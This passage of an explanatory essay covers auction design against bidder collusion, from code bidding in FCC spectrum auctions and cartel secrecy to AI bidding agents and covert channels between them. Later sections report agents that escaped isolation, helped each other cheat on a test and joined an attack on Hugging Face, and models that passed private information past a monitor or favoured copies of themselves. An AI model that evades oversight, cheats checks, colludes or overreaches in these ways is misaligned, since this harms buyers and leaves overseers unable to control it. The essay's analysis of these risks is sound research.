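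Bidders can also use open bids to communicate without talking. Klemperer describes a German auction of ten blocks of radio spectrum in 1999, where each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10%. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. T-Mobil, Mannesmann's only serious rival, took the bids as an offer to split the blocks evenly at 20 million. It bid 20 million on the first five and did not outbid Mannesmann on the other five, and the auction ended after two rounds.

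Bidders can use the same channel for threats. In an American spectrum auction in 1996–97, U.S. West was competing with McLeod for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences it had shown no earlier interest in, outbidding McLeod on both. McLeod gave up on Rochester. Neither manoeuvre would have been possible in a single round of sealed bids, because bidders learn of rivals' offers only when it is too late to respond.

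The best-known comparison of the two formats uses timber sales by the US Forest Service, which has held both kinds of auction. *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano, 2011) found that sealed auctions attracted more small bidders, that these bidders won more of the timber, and that revenue could also be higher. This is good evidence for sealed bids but weaker evidence about bidding rings, because a model in which bidders decide whether to take part could account for the size of these effects. Older timber studies that Klemperer cites support this explanation, since sealed auctions seem only slightly more profitable when the number of bidders is the same.

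Sealed auctions attract small bidders, who have little hope of winning an ascending auction. In 1995, Glaxo offered £9 billion for the drugs company Wellcome and let it be known that it would almost certainly top any rival bid. Two other firms had considered offering about £10 billion and £11 billion, but they stayed out because bidding would have cost tens of millions of pounds and Glaxo could have outbid them. In a sealed auction, Glaxo would have had to guess how much was enough, and might have guessed too low. Sealed bids also make a ring of colluding bidders less attractive, since outsiders may enter in the hope of beating it.

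Sealing bids does little, however, if a bidder already knows it has no rivals. When Britain sold regional television franchises by sealed bid in 1991, several regions sold for between £9.36 and £15.88 per head of population. In the Midlands, the only bidder had worked out that nobody else had prepared the detailed programming plan the rules required. It won with a bid of one-twentieth of a penny per head.

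Sealing bids also does less to prevent collusion when the same bidders meet repeatedly. Investigators have uncovered bidding rings in first-price tenders for school milk and infrastructure. If the seller publishes the bids after each tender, a bidder who breaks the ring's agreement goes unnoticed for only one round, a delay that patient agents can easily tolerate. Klemperer accepts that bidders can signal and retaliate across a series of sealed auctions, but thinks this is usually harder than in a series of ascending ones.

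### What the seal costs, and a compromise

Hiding bids from a ring also hides them from honest bidders. Cramton (1998) argues in *Ascending Auctions* that the information in open bidding can help bidders enforce collusion but can also help them discover what the object is worth. Suppose several firms want a mobile-phone licence that would earn them all about the same amount, but none knows how much. The firm with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and may pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Careful bidders protect themselves by bidding less. In an ascending auction, a firm that sees others still bidding at a high price can have more confidence in its own estimate and bid higher.

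Sealed bids can have the advantage if one bidder is much stronger than the others. In an ascending auction, a weak firm beats a strong one only at a price the strong firm refuses to match, which suggests the price is too high. Klemperer thinks this happened in the 1995 American auction of mobile-phone licences. Pacific Telephone, which already ran the local network in California, had a clear advantage in Los Angeles, and bidding stopped at $26 per head. Chicago, where the main local operator was ineligible, fetched $31 per head, although the industry considered it less valuable. Cramton likewise favours sealed bids when competition is weak or some bidders start with an advantage, and expects ascending auctions to do better in most other cases.

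First-price bidders also have to guess what their rivals will bid. When Brazil privatised the bank Banespa, the Spanish bank BSCH bid over 7 billion reals, 5 billion more than it needed to win. The seller gained from this mistake, but managers who fear making one may oppose the format. A bidder can also guess too low and lose an object it valued more than its rivals did, which is why objects in the sealed auctions in Amsterdam more often went to a student who didn't value them most. Small firms may decide that the market research needed to guess well isn't worth the expense.

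Klemperer proposes a compromise, the Anglo-Dutch auction, in which the price rises openly until two bidders remain, and each then submits a final sealed bid no lower than the current price. The winner pays its own bid. Bidders learn something from the open stage, and the object is more likely than in a purely sealed auction to go to someone who values it highly. The sealed stage gives weaker firms some chance of winning, and lets one finalist break a deal with the other, who cannot then respond.

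This last argument works best when both members of a ring expect to reach the final. If B had promised to drop out early, A would be warned by seeing B in the final, and could bid 8 and leave B with nothing. Klemperer conjectures that Anglo-Dutch auctions might raise more money than either pure format, even without attracting extra bidders.

### Keeping the seal

A first-price auction stops a ring only if the bids stay hidden. Suppose the auctioneer gives A a "last look", which lets A see B's bid and reply before the close. A can then bid 2 and wait. If B cheats by bidding 2.01, A can outbid it, and can do the same to any bid below 10. The ring is then as safe as it would be in an ascending auction, even though the auction is nominally sealed.

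Auctioneers can undermine sealed bidding without meaning to help colluding bidders. The sale of the American company RJR Nabisco went through several sealed rounds, each supposedly final. Klemperer points out that a seller who will reopen the bidding for a higher offer is really running an ascending auction. Directors are strongly tempted to do this in takeovers, because shareholders may sue them for rejecting a higher offer.

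*Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel, 2026) analyses this temptation mathematically. Its main case is the blockchain Ethereum, where a participant called a proposer sells specialised firms the right to assemble the next block of transactions. Some of these firms can react faster than others, so a proposer could show them the slower firms' bids just before the auction closes. This isn't profitable if only one firm is fast, since that firm could win by barely topping the best bid it was shown. But two or more fast firms would compete against each other, so a proposer who has made no binding promise does best by leaking the bids.

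Yet the same proposer would do at least as well by committing beforehand to leak nothing. But once the bids arrive, it wants to break that promise. Mazorra and colleagues suggest three ways to make the promise believable. A large proposer can stake its reputation on it, a proposer can use secure hardware that keeps the bids from leaking, or it can hand the auction to an intermediary that bidders trust. Bidders who don't believe the promise have a reason to bid at the last possible moment, leaving no time for their bids to be shared. The analysis assumes that bidders compete, so it explains why a seller might leak bids but not how colluding bidders would use them.

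### AI bidders

Most of the evidence on how language models bid is about competition. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in seven auction settings, usually with three copies of one model bidding against each other. Each bidder received a value for the item, or a rough estimate of it, and was told to maximise its expected profit. The bidders couldn't communicate, and no experiment included a bidding ring.

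Shah and colleagues measured how far bids strayed from what theory recommends. The recommended bid is the object's full value in a second-price auction and two-thirds of the value in their first-price auction with three bidders, to leave room for a profit. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed by an average of 28% of the typical recommended bid in first-price auctions and 9% in second-price ones, compared with about 25% and 6% for people in earlier experiments. Like people, it usually bid too much in first-price auctions. When bidders' values tended to rise and fall together, it missed by 11% with second-price sealed bids and by less than 1% in an ascending auction.

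GPT-5-mini, the newest model (August 2025), bid almost exactly in line with theory whenever it knew the object's value. It did much worse when it had only an estimate of a value common to all bidders. The winner's curse was worse for all five models in first-price auctions than in second-price ones.

The results of Shah and colleagues, who weren't studying collusion, suggest two opposing effects on it. A model that calculates its best bid as accurately as GPT-5-mini should notice that it can take the object from a ring for 2.01. But models that overbid in first-price auctions would gain more from ending the competition, which is why, according to Hu and colleagues, rings are popular among people. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

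Simpler learning algorithms can reach low prices without making an agreement that one of them could break. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz simulated repeated auctions between Q-learning programs, which try different bids and keep updating their estimates of how well each one pays. The programs learned to compete in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions without extra feedback, they settled on bids well below what the object was worth to them. A first-price bidder has an incentive to outbid its rival by as little as possible, and Banchio and Skrzypacz found that this helped the programs return to low bids together after experimenting.

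This reverses the usual ranking, in which first-price auctions resist rings better. The programs competed harder when the auctioneer told them the lowest bid that would have won, because they could then work out what they would have earned from bids they hadn't tried. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its advertising auctions to first-price rules. But the same information would help A and B collude, since it would show a losing bidder whether its partner had kept to the agreed price.

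## Anonymity and limits on what bidders are told

A restrictor can hide who made an offer as well as its price. Suppose five cleaning firms now compete for the hospital's monthly contract, and their agents have agreed to take turns winning it at $120,000. In April, the agent whose turn it is loses to a quote of $119,000. If the hospital names the winner, the other firms can retaliate against that firm alone, perhaps by undercutting it at a clinic it already cleans. If the hospital publishes only the price, they know that somebody cheated but not who. They could still start a price war at the hospital, but that would hurt the firms that kept to the agreement as much as the one that broke it.

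Colluding bidders also need to know who is bidding in order to reward each other. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, point out that bidding rings often collect money only from the member that wins and pay it to the members that held back. If the auctioneer keeps the list of registered bidders secret, a member can win under a second name and tell its partners that an outsider outbid them. A ring that foresees this has to find another way to share the gain or give up colluding.

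Anonymity doesn't hide who cheated when there are only two bidders, because the one that didn't cheat knows it was the other. It is also hard to maintain for some kinds of work. Even if the hospital kept the winner's name off its website, rivals could soon identify the winner by its vans in the car park.

### Signals in the American spectrum auctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, used to tell bidders nearly everything about each other's bids. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it sold 1,479 mobile-phone licences in a single auction, three in each of 493 numbered local markets. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) explains that after each of the 276 rounds, the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name and the time. It had good reason to, because the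 technology was new and nobody was sure what the licences were worth.

Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so a bidder could use the last three digits to identify a market by its number at almost no cost. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, call this code bidding. Their main example is the pair of bids described earlier, in which U.S. West used the digits 378 to warn McLeod off Rochester. The first bid topped McLeod's leading bid of $287,000 in Waterloo, Iowa, and McLeod had to offer $345,000, $58,000 more than its previous bid, to get Waterloo back.

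U.S. West could target McLeod with these bids because the FCC's reports showed where McLeod was leading. If the reports had left out bidders' names, U.S. West would have known that another bidder wanted Rochester, but not where to retaliate.

The Department of Justice explains that a company might bid on an unexpected licence because it wanted the licence, because it had to stay active to keep its right to bid later, or because it wanted to warn off a rival. A market number in the last digits of the bid removed most of the doubt about which reason applied.

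Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won 476 licences, about 40% of the spectrum measured by the population it covered. In the two blocks open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Yet Cramton and Schwartz found that prices were not appreciably lower in the markets where a winner had used signals to warn off competitors. They argue that signalling may still have lowered prices, because bidders may signal where competition is fiercest, and a company known to retaliate may pay less even where it never has to. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave the comparison between six companies and everyone else as the main evidence, and those six may have differed in other ways.

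The meaning of the bids is also partly a guess. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial, and an analyst told the trade publication RCR Wireless that some bidders ended their bids with three-digit lucky numbers.

### How the regulator responded

The FCC already restricted what bidders could tell each other about their strategies during an auction. RCR Wireless' *FCC Fines U S West, Western Wireless for PCS Bidding Talk* reports that it fined the two companies for one such exchange. The FCC thought the conversation had made Western less likely to compete where U.S. West was interested, and had given Western more information about demand for a licence it wanted.

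Code bids were harder to punish under these rules because bidders could use them without talking to each other. A Justice Department official told the Los Angeles Times, in *3 Wireless Firms Settle Bid-Rigging Suits*, that bidders could communicate through the bidding process itself. The FCC fined one company, Mercury PCS, $650,000, or $50,000 per signal, according to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. Mercury replied that everyone had been doing it and that no rule described it as collusion. RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings* reported that the FCC later withdrew the fine because its rules had not made clear that such bids were forbidden. The FCC also referred the case to the Justice Department.

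In November 1998 the Department of Justice sued Mercury and two other bidders, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding, alleging that they had used coded bids to agree not to compete. All three settled. Omnipoint admitted nothing, but its proposed settlement barred it for ten years from submitting FCC bids that contained any number or code identifying a licence.

The FCC also introduced "click-box" bidding, in which a bidder picks one of nine permitted amounts for each licence instead of typing in its own. Three free digits have 1,000 possible values, enough to identify any of the 493 markets, but a single choice from nine can identify only nine. Bidders could still identify any market with three choices, which allow 729 combinations, but they would need to agree on a code beforehand. Signalling would also cost them money, because each step between the permitted amounts changes the price by a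 meaningful amount.

Fixed increments don't prevent retaliation. U.S. West could still have outbid McLeod in Waterloo, and McLeod could probably have worked out why. Cramton and Schwartz note that retaliating bids often had a clear meaning without any code. So in some later auctions the FCC also concealed who had made each bid until the bidding was over, which makes it harder to choose a target. But bidders can sometimes guess who made a bid. According to the Department of Justice, they studied the licences their rivals had bought in earlier auctions to predict which ones those rivals would need next. For example, a regional company trying to fill a gap in its network would be easy to recognise.

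Hiding bidders' names would have done even less in the German spectrum auction of 1999, where Mannesmann's opening bids invited T-Mobil to split ten blocks evenly. T-Mobil was Mannesmann's only serious rival, so both knew who was bidding. Restricting bids to a menu of fixed amounts might have made the offer less clear, since it depended on Mannesmann being able to bid an exact figure. But Mannesmann could still have hinted at a split by bidding low on five blocks and high on the other five.

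### Strangers and friends

Online marketplaces hide names for the same reason. By 2007, eBay let sellers conceal bidders' names and required it for more valuable items. *Anonymity deters collusion in hard-close auctions* (Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, 2007) tested whether hiding names was worthwhile by having groups of three students bid for three objects at the same time.

Each auction had six stages, and the students could raise their bids at every stage. The highest bidder for each object after the sixth stage won it and paid about as much as the second-highest bid. Nobody could respond to a bid made in the final stage. The same three students played 16 rounds together without talking, and in each round the computer drew a new value between 100 and 200 for each student and object.

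A group of students could earn far more by colluding. If each had a different favourite object, each could take it for almost nothing. But if favourites are random, three students choosing among three objects will all have different favourites in only 6 of 27 cases (22%), so they usually needed a less obvious plan. Any student could also cheat by bidding for everything in the last stage, which gives the game the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

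Six groups consisted of strangers who never learned who their partners were. The other ten consisted of friends who had signed up together, and the experimenters asked them to stand up so that each could see who was bidding as "yellow", "red" or "blue".

| | Strangers | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 146.72 | 106.31 |
| Seller's revenue, as a share of competitive revenue | 98% | 71% |
| Bidders' average profit per object | 8.31 | 19.56 |
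| Objects won by the student who valued them most | 86% | 67% |

Prices were 38% higher among strangers than among friends. Most of that difference came from four groups of friends. In one of them, a student bid 200 for each of the three objects in the first round and lost money on all of them. Her friends then bid zero in every remaining round, perhaps because they expected her to share the money later, and she won all 48 objects. In another group, the friends took turns. When Füllbrunn and Neugebauer left out these four groups, the remaining friends did not earn significantly more than the strangers.

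The strangers were only partly anonymous, because they kept the same colours throughout. They could see that "red" had cheated and punish "red" in the next round, but they still failed to collude. The friends' advantage therefore probably came from their relationship outside the laboratory. They may have trusted each other more, or known that they could settle up afterwards. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer didn't test friends who bid without knowing who was who, so their experiment can't separate the effect of friendship from that of revealing names.

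Relationships outside the auction also matter in real cartels. Marshall and Marx expect hiding bidders' identities to work best against rings that exist only to rig bids and whose members change from sale to sale. They expect it to have much less effect on large international cartels, whose members deal with each other constantly and can see who is exceeding an agreed market share.

### Hiding the winners at a flower auction

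Prices may rise after a seller hides bidders' names even if the bidders were not colluding. In *Information Transparency in B2B Auction Markets*, Lu, Gupta and colleagues studied the Dutch flower auctions, where the price falls on a clock until a buyer stops it. That buyer takes as many units as it wants, and the clock restarts for the rest. The screen normally shows the winner's bidder number, which a company may use for years.

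For three weeks in late 2012, one auction site stopped showing winning bidders' numbers on a clock used to sell chrysanthemums. Lu and colleagues compared its prices with those at another site, about 60 kilometres away, that still showed them. Average prices rose by about 18% where the numbers were hidden and 11% where they were shown. After adjusting for differences between the flowers and other factors, they estimated that hiding the numbers had raised prices by about 6%. The effect disappeared when the first site showed the numbers again.

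Lu and colleagues then tried to find out why. If buyers had been taking turns to bid, they should have started winning in the same auctions more often once they could no longer check on each other. The 59 buyers who fitted this pattern saw their prices rise no more than other buyers' prices. Another 58 buyers seemed to have been following particular competitors, buying after them in the same auctions. The prices these followers paid rose nearly five percentage points more than other buyers' prices.

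Lu and colleagues concluded that hiding the numbers mainly made it harder for buyers to imitate each other. They looked for rings indirectly, so they may have missed one. But if they are right, the growers earned more because honest buyers lost a useful guide to what the flowers were worth.

### When secrecy helps a cartel

In several European cases, cartels deliberately kept their members' data private, although economists have usually assumed that cartels want as much information as possible about their members. Firms in a graphite cartel passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so all of them learned the total but not one another's figures. Firms in three other cartels sent their data to an intermediary that returned only industry-wide figures. These cartels were plainly illegal, so they probably didn't keep the data private to comply with competition law.

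In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) explain how more information can weaken a cartel. Information helps the cartel detect cheating and set prices that suit current conditions, but it also helps a member choose the best moment to cheat. This last effect can outweigh the other two if each firm agrees to stay out of the others' home markets. A firm notices when a rival enters its home market, so it doesn't need detailed reports to catch a cheat, and it doesn't need to know about demand elsewhere to set its own prices. The reports would mainly help it decide when to invade another firm's market.

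Suppose a firm could earn 12 by invading a rival's market in a busy month and 4 in a quiet one, and the two are equally likely. An invasion would end the cartel and cost the firm 10 in future profit. If the firm can't tell which kind of month it is, it expects to gain 8 by invading, which is less than it would lose, so it stays out. If it learns from recent sales figures that the month is busy, it expects to gain 12, so it invades and the cartel ends.

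The result depends on the cartel dividing up markets in this way. Hiding the data still hurts firms that need it to notice cheating, and Sugaya and Wolitzky have shown elsewhere that full transparency is best for colluding firms in some standard models of competition. However, Wolitzky told MIT News that firms under investigation sometimes argue that they can't have been colluding because they shared so little information, a defence that the theory does undermine.

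*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) describes a ring of building contractors in the Japanese town of Kumatori who took turns winning the town's sealed-bid tenders. In 2006 the town invited five of them to bid for a housing project about 17 times the size of their usual jobs, which made cheating on the ring much more tempting. The chosen winner arranged for the others to be told what to bid but kept its own bid secret. Its bid was below the next-lowest by 11.4% of the town's maximum price, compared with an average gap of 0.94% in the ring's other tenders.

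In the earlier example of a ring with two members, B could cheat by bidding 2.01 because it knew that A would bid 2. A member that doesn't know the chosen winner's bid has to guess what would beat it. If it guesses wrong, it loses the contract and may also be punished. Kawai and colleagues show that the chosen winner can earn more by picking its bid at random and telling nobody. The ring in Kumatori still gave up some profit, because the winner had to bid well below what it had told the others to bid. The court accepted that the winner had done this to make its bid hard to guess, though a single tender is weak evidence for the theory.

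A shared pricing algorithm could control what firms across a whole industry know about demand. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), Sugaya and Wolitzky analyse an intermediary that observes demand and decides what to tell competing firms to maximise their joint profit. In their model, the intermediary does best by reporting demand accurately up to a threshold and concealing how far demand exceeds it, because firms gain most from cheating when demand is very high. A regulator who saw that each firm received only vague data might mistake this for a safeguard against collusion.

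### What anonymity costs

Anonymity makes it easier to bid under false names. Russian auctions of oil and gas leases needed at least two registered bidders to go ahead. Marshall and Marx found that many auctions with exactly two ended after one bid, and that many participating companies never won anything. It looks as if a single bidder had often registered twice or arranged for someone else to register. AI agents would make this easier, because a firm can run as many copies of an agent as it likes. The hospital could check each bidder's identity without revealing it to the others, but then a ring member could no longer cheat its partners by bidding under a second name.

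Hiding names also reduces the number of people who could notice collusion. The investigation of Mercury began when a competitor, High Plains Wireless, complained about Mercury's bids, and Cramton and Schwartz could study the auction only because the FCC had published who bid what. A dishonest auctioneer can also favour a bidder more easily when less information is public, though Marshall and Marx think that automating the auction greatly reduces this risk. Publishing the names after the sale would help investigators, but it would also let a ring's members see who owed money to whom.

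Honest bidders sometimes use the names too. In the spectrum auctions, knowing which companies were bidding where helped others predict which technical standards would spread, how much handsets would cost and where customers could roam. Anonymity also hides reputations when agents deal with one another directly, because an agent can't check whether an unnamed partner delivered what it promised last time. The hospital avoids this problem because it can hide the firms from one another and still check how well each one cleaned last year.

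### Copies, partners and writing style

An AI agent may treat a rival differently if it learns that the rival is a copy of itself. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tested three recent models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to keep running. Each model chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. Perrault and Wilder varied how they described the other model, and sometimes added that future partners would see a record of its choices.

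OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as highly as its own when the description called that model its "continuation" or its "fork", or said it had similar goals, and less highly otherwise. Sol would usually accept being shut down to earn 10,000 extra credits for a "continuation", but almost never for a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more to unfamiliar models when their choices would be public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every partner, and publicity made little difference. It favoured its own copies only when Perrault and Wilder said they would repeat the test many times and score the model on its average credits. Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish when told this.

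These results suggest that anonymity would remove one reason for Sol to help a copy of itself, and would stop Sol and GLM from building a reputation. It would probably affect Fable less, since Fable cooperated with strangers too. But the models' generosity in these tests did not harm any buyer or principal, so the results may not predict whether the models would collude. Perrault and Wilder also warn that small changes in wording can greatly alter how current models behave. Copies may also act alike without knowing that they are copies, as they did in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma.

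If agents exchange text, their writing style might reveal who they are even after a platform removes their names. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether this happens in markets. If four of the five cleaning firms use the same model, an agent can't tell from that model's usual phrases which of them undercut the others in April. But the phrases might be enough to convince an agent that it is dealing with copies of itself, which could matter for a model like Sol.

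Agents that submit only prices may still be recognizable by their bidding habits. One might always quote in round thousands while another quotes exact figures such as $118,764, and over many tenders a rival could learn to tell them apart. Restricting bids to a menu of fixed amounts would remove some of these clues, along with any deliberate code. An agent can also claim to be a rival's copy or old partner. If the platform hides identities, the rival can't check the claim, and an outsider trying to break up the ring could make it too.

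## Closing and narrowing the channels between agents

Sealed bids and hidden names limit what agents can learn from an auction, but the agents may still be able to contact one another some other way. In decreasing order of severity, a restrictor can forbid contact, route it all through a mediator, confine messages to a fixed form, or limit their length and frequency.

These restrictions can be compared by how many bits each still lets the agents send. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among *M* options carries log₂ *M* bits. The three free digits in an American spectrum bid could carry about 10 bits, while the later menu of nine bid amounts could carry about 3.

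### From no contact to short messages

An agent that can't contact other agents reads the tender documents, does its work and submits a quote on its own. Cutting off contact rules out a lot of useful coordination. Two small cleaning firms can't arrange a joint bid for a hospital that neither could clean alone. Agents working on the same job can't divide it between them, and an agent that finds a mistake in the documents can't warn the others.

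In a mediated system, agents communicate only with a mediator, which decides what to pass on. In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues describe an auction among people that worked this way. The Maccabi Health Fund, an Israeli health insurer and provider, invited several insurance companies to its offices and seated them in separate rooms after a search for phones. An auctioneer went from room to room, announcing the results of each round and taking the next bids. A mediator can pass on a correction to the documents, but every exchange takes longer, and firms planning a joint bid would have to reveal their costs to it.

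A fixed form lets agents write to each other directly, but only in fields that the restrictor has chosen, such as a price and a date. This works well for routine dealings, but not for anything the form's designer didn't foresee. For example, a cleaning firm's agent couldn't explain that its quote is high because the documents count one ward twice. Agents can also use the fields to send signals. A price that can be any whole thousand from $80,000 to $120,000 has 41 possible values, so it can carry more than 5 bits.

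Limits on the length or frequency of messages still let agents write anything that fits. The five-character limit that Agrawal and colleagues tried leaves just enough room for a price such as "$120k". A limit this tight mainly removes explanations, so a reviewing agent could report that code is faulty but not why. A limit of one message a day would delay an urgent warning about a flooded ward but barely hinder firms that collude on monthly tenders.

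### Lampson's bill

Computer scientists studied leaky channels long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone can run a program on confidential data without trusting the program's owner. Suppose the hospital gives its patient records to a program that plans ward staffing. The owner has to be paid but shouldn't learn anything about the patients. The confinement problem is to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. Lampson noted that a customer who gets bad work has the work itself as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

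The program could send its owner a message or leave a file for the owner to find. A careful operating system can block both. But the owner also has to see the bill, and the program could hide information in the amount. If an honest bill would come to about $500, the program could convey between 6 and 7 bits by choosing among the 100 possible values for the cents. The program could also signal by varying how heavily it uses the computer, which would affect the speed of other programs on the machine. Lampson pointed out that this works with any nonzero effect, although the information may get through very slowly.

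The simplest remedy is total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer set anything observable to outsiders that the program could otherwise vary. The hospital would calculate its own bill from a published price list, and the program's owner could accept or refuse the job. Lampson compared this to the purchase orders that industrial firms already used. The operating system might also have to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to hide how much work the program is doing.

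All this can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting how much information the channel can carry. He estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry only a few bits or tens of bits.

He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale in July 2026 while testing its models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work in isolation, each on its own virtual computer, but found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure, which they could access because some tasks required them to install software.

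According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents helped each other cheat on the test in this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

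Agents had already communicated like this during training in May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared system for other reasons, which erased the agents' messages, but the agents were soon communicating again. The people who led the rebuild didn't realise how much this activity mattered.

OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to one another and doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself. It believes the unauthorised communication began when models carried this training over to tasks they were meant to do alone. The main model involved was unreleased and ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence of how often isolation fails in ordinary use. But it shows that capable agents can defeat isolation even when a leading AI company sets it up.

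### When one bit is enough

Lampson's advice to shrink a channel assumes that a smaller leak does less harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that this isn't necessarily true if the sender and receiver are strategic, meaning they can reason about what to send and how the other will interpret it.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and each record contains 10,000 bits. If the staffing program can hide 6 or 7 bits in each monthly bill, it would need more than 100,000 years to leak all the records. Leaking random fragments would probably do little harm. But if the program's owner wants to know which patient is a government minister, two bills are enough, because their cents have 10,000 possible combinations and there are only 1,000 patients. One more bit would reveal whether the minister has a particular disease.

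If the program and its owner can each identify the most important fact on their own, they don't need to use the channel to agree on which one to send. Schroeder de Witt compares this to a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. In his example, an ordinary program has no more reason to leak a customer's credit score than anything else in the customer's file, but a strategic one can work out that leaking the score would do the most damage.

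Schroeder de Witt accepts that in one sense the program is only compressing its message, and Lampson's kind of limit already allows for any code the sender might use. But he argues that a strategic sender chooses what to keep based on the harm it will do. He acknowledges that other researchers already measure leaks by their value to an adversary. His contribution is to point out that people who restrict channels often treat a limit on information as a limit on harm.

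The same argument applies to price-fixing. Suppose two sellers can each fulfil a contract at a cost of 60, and the buyer will pay up to 100. If they compete, the price falls to about 60. If their agents can exchange 1,000 bits before each contract, about enough for a sentence or two, they can agree that one will quote 100 and the other will stay out. The buyer then pays about 40 more than if the sellers had competed.

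Now suppose the restrictor cuts the channel to one bit per contract, removing 99.9% of its capacity. The agents can use that bit to signal whose turn it is, so the price is still 100 and the buyer still loses 40. Longer messages couldn't have increased that loss, since the buyer never pays more than 100. The agents might manage without the bit by taking strict turns, but the bit lets them change the order when, for example, one firm has no staff free.

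Whether the agents keep to their agreement still depends on how patient they are and how soon they notice cheating, because the bit doesn't bind them to it. An agent that undercuts out of turn gains just under 40. If the other notices at once and competes from then on, the cheater loses an expected 20 on every later contract, assuming each seller would have had an even chance of winning it. Keeping to the turns is therefore more profitable than cheating if the discount factor is at least 2/3, whether the agents can exchange 1,000 bits or one.

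Limiting how often the agents can communicate may not help the buyer either. If they can send only one bit for every ten contracts, they can use that bit to settle who wins the first contract and then take turns winning the rest.

### Three conditions for trusting a narrow channel

Schroeder de Witt accepts that Lampson's limits on information hold for strategic agents too. But he argues that such a limit also limits harm only if at least one of these conditions is met:

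- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough background to settle on a harmful fact without discussing it.
- The channel's remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to report the fact.

It is hard to show that a language model isn't strategic, because nobody can fully specify how it will behave. But people deciding whether to restrict communication between agents can at least run tests. For example, *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, gives agents a secret channel and checks whether they use it to collude without being told to. It compares their behavior with that of the same agents without the channel. Agents that behave well in such a test may still collude when the stakes or the task are different.

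The condition about shared background might hold for two unrelated programs that have never interacted. It is less likely to hold for two copies of one model, which have the same training and tend to make the same choices. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models settled on the same conventions with little discussion. Narrowing a channel is also too late if the agents have already agreed on a code over a wider one.

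The condition about capacity often holds when the harm is spread over many bits, as it would be if the owner needed all the patient records. It fails for the two sellers, because whose turn it is has an entropy of at most one bit. Rare facts can take even less. If a proportion *p* of patients has a certain disease, the entropy of each patient's status is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

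For a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, this comes to about 0.011 bits per patient. The program could report the status of all 1,000 patients in about 11 bits on average, which would fit in the cents digits of two bills.

Schroeder de Witt's argument is about what strategic agents could do, and he doesn't measure how often they do it. *Despite Instructions* (2026) provides some evidence that they are able to, finding that some recent models, though not all, could convey private information to a partner even when a monitor audited every message.

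Schroeder de Witt concludes that if none of the conditions holds, the restrictor would have to remove the channel rather than just reduce it. Since he doubts that anyone can remove every channel between capable agents, he recommends limiting the damage they could do together. For example, if the buyer could do the work itself for 75, it would never pay the sellers more than that, so collusion could cost it at most 15 per contract, however much the sellers talked.

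### Protocols with only one valid message

Cryptographers have found ways to remove one kind of channel completely. A cryptographic protocol, which is a precise set of rules for exchanging messages, can let bidders work out who has won an auction without revealing their bids to anyone, even the auctioneer. This would stop auctioneers from leaking bids, but such protocols depend on random numbers to keep the bids secret, so the same bid can take a huge number of equally valid encrypted forms. A bidder could choose among these forms to send a partner a signal that nobody else could detect.

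Lepinski, Micali and shelat showed in *Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005) that a protocol can prevent these signals even though nobody can detect them. They start from an ideal version of a game, such as poker, in which each player sits in a sealed cage and can communicate only with a trusted dealer. A protocol is collusion-free if cheating players can achieve no more with it than they could from the cages. More exactly, for any group of cheating players using the protocol, there must be a group of caged cheating players whose results no efficient algorithm can distinguish from theirs.

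In the protocol, the players generate all the random numbers they will need before anyone receives cards. They commit to these numbers so that they can't change them later. The players could hide signals at this stage, but they have no cards to tell each other about yet, and they could have talked beforehand anyway.

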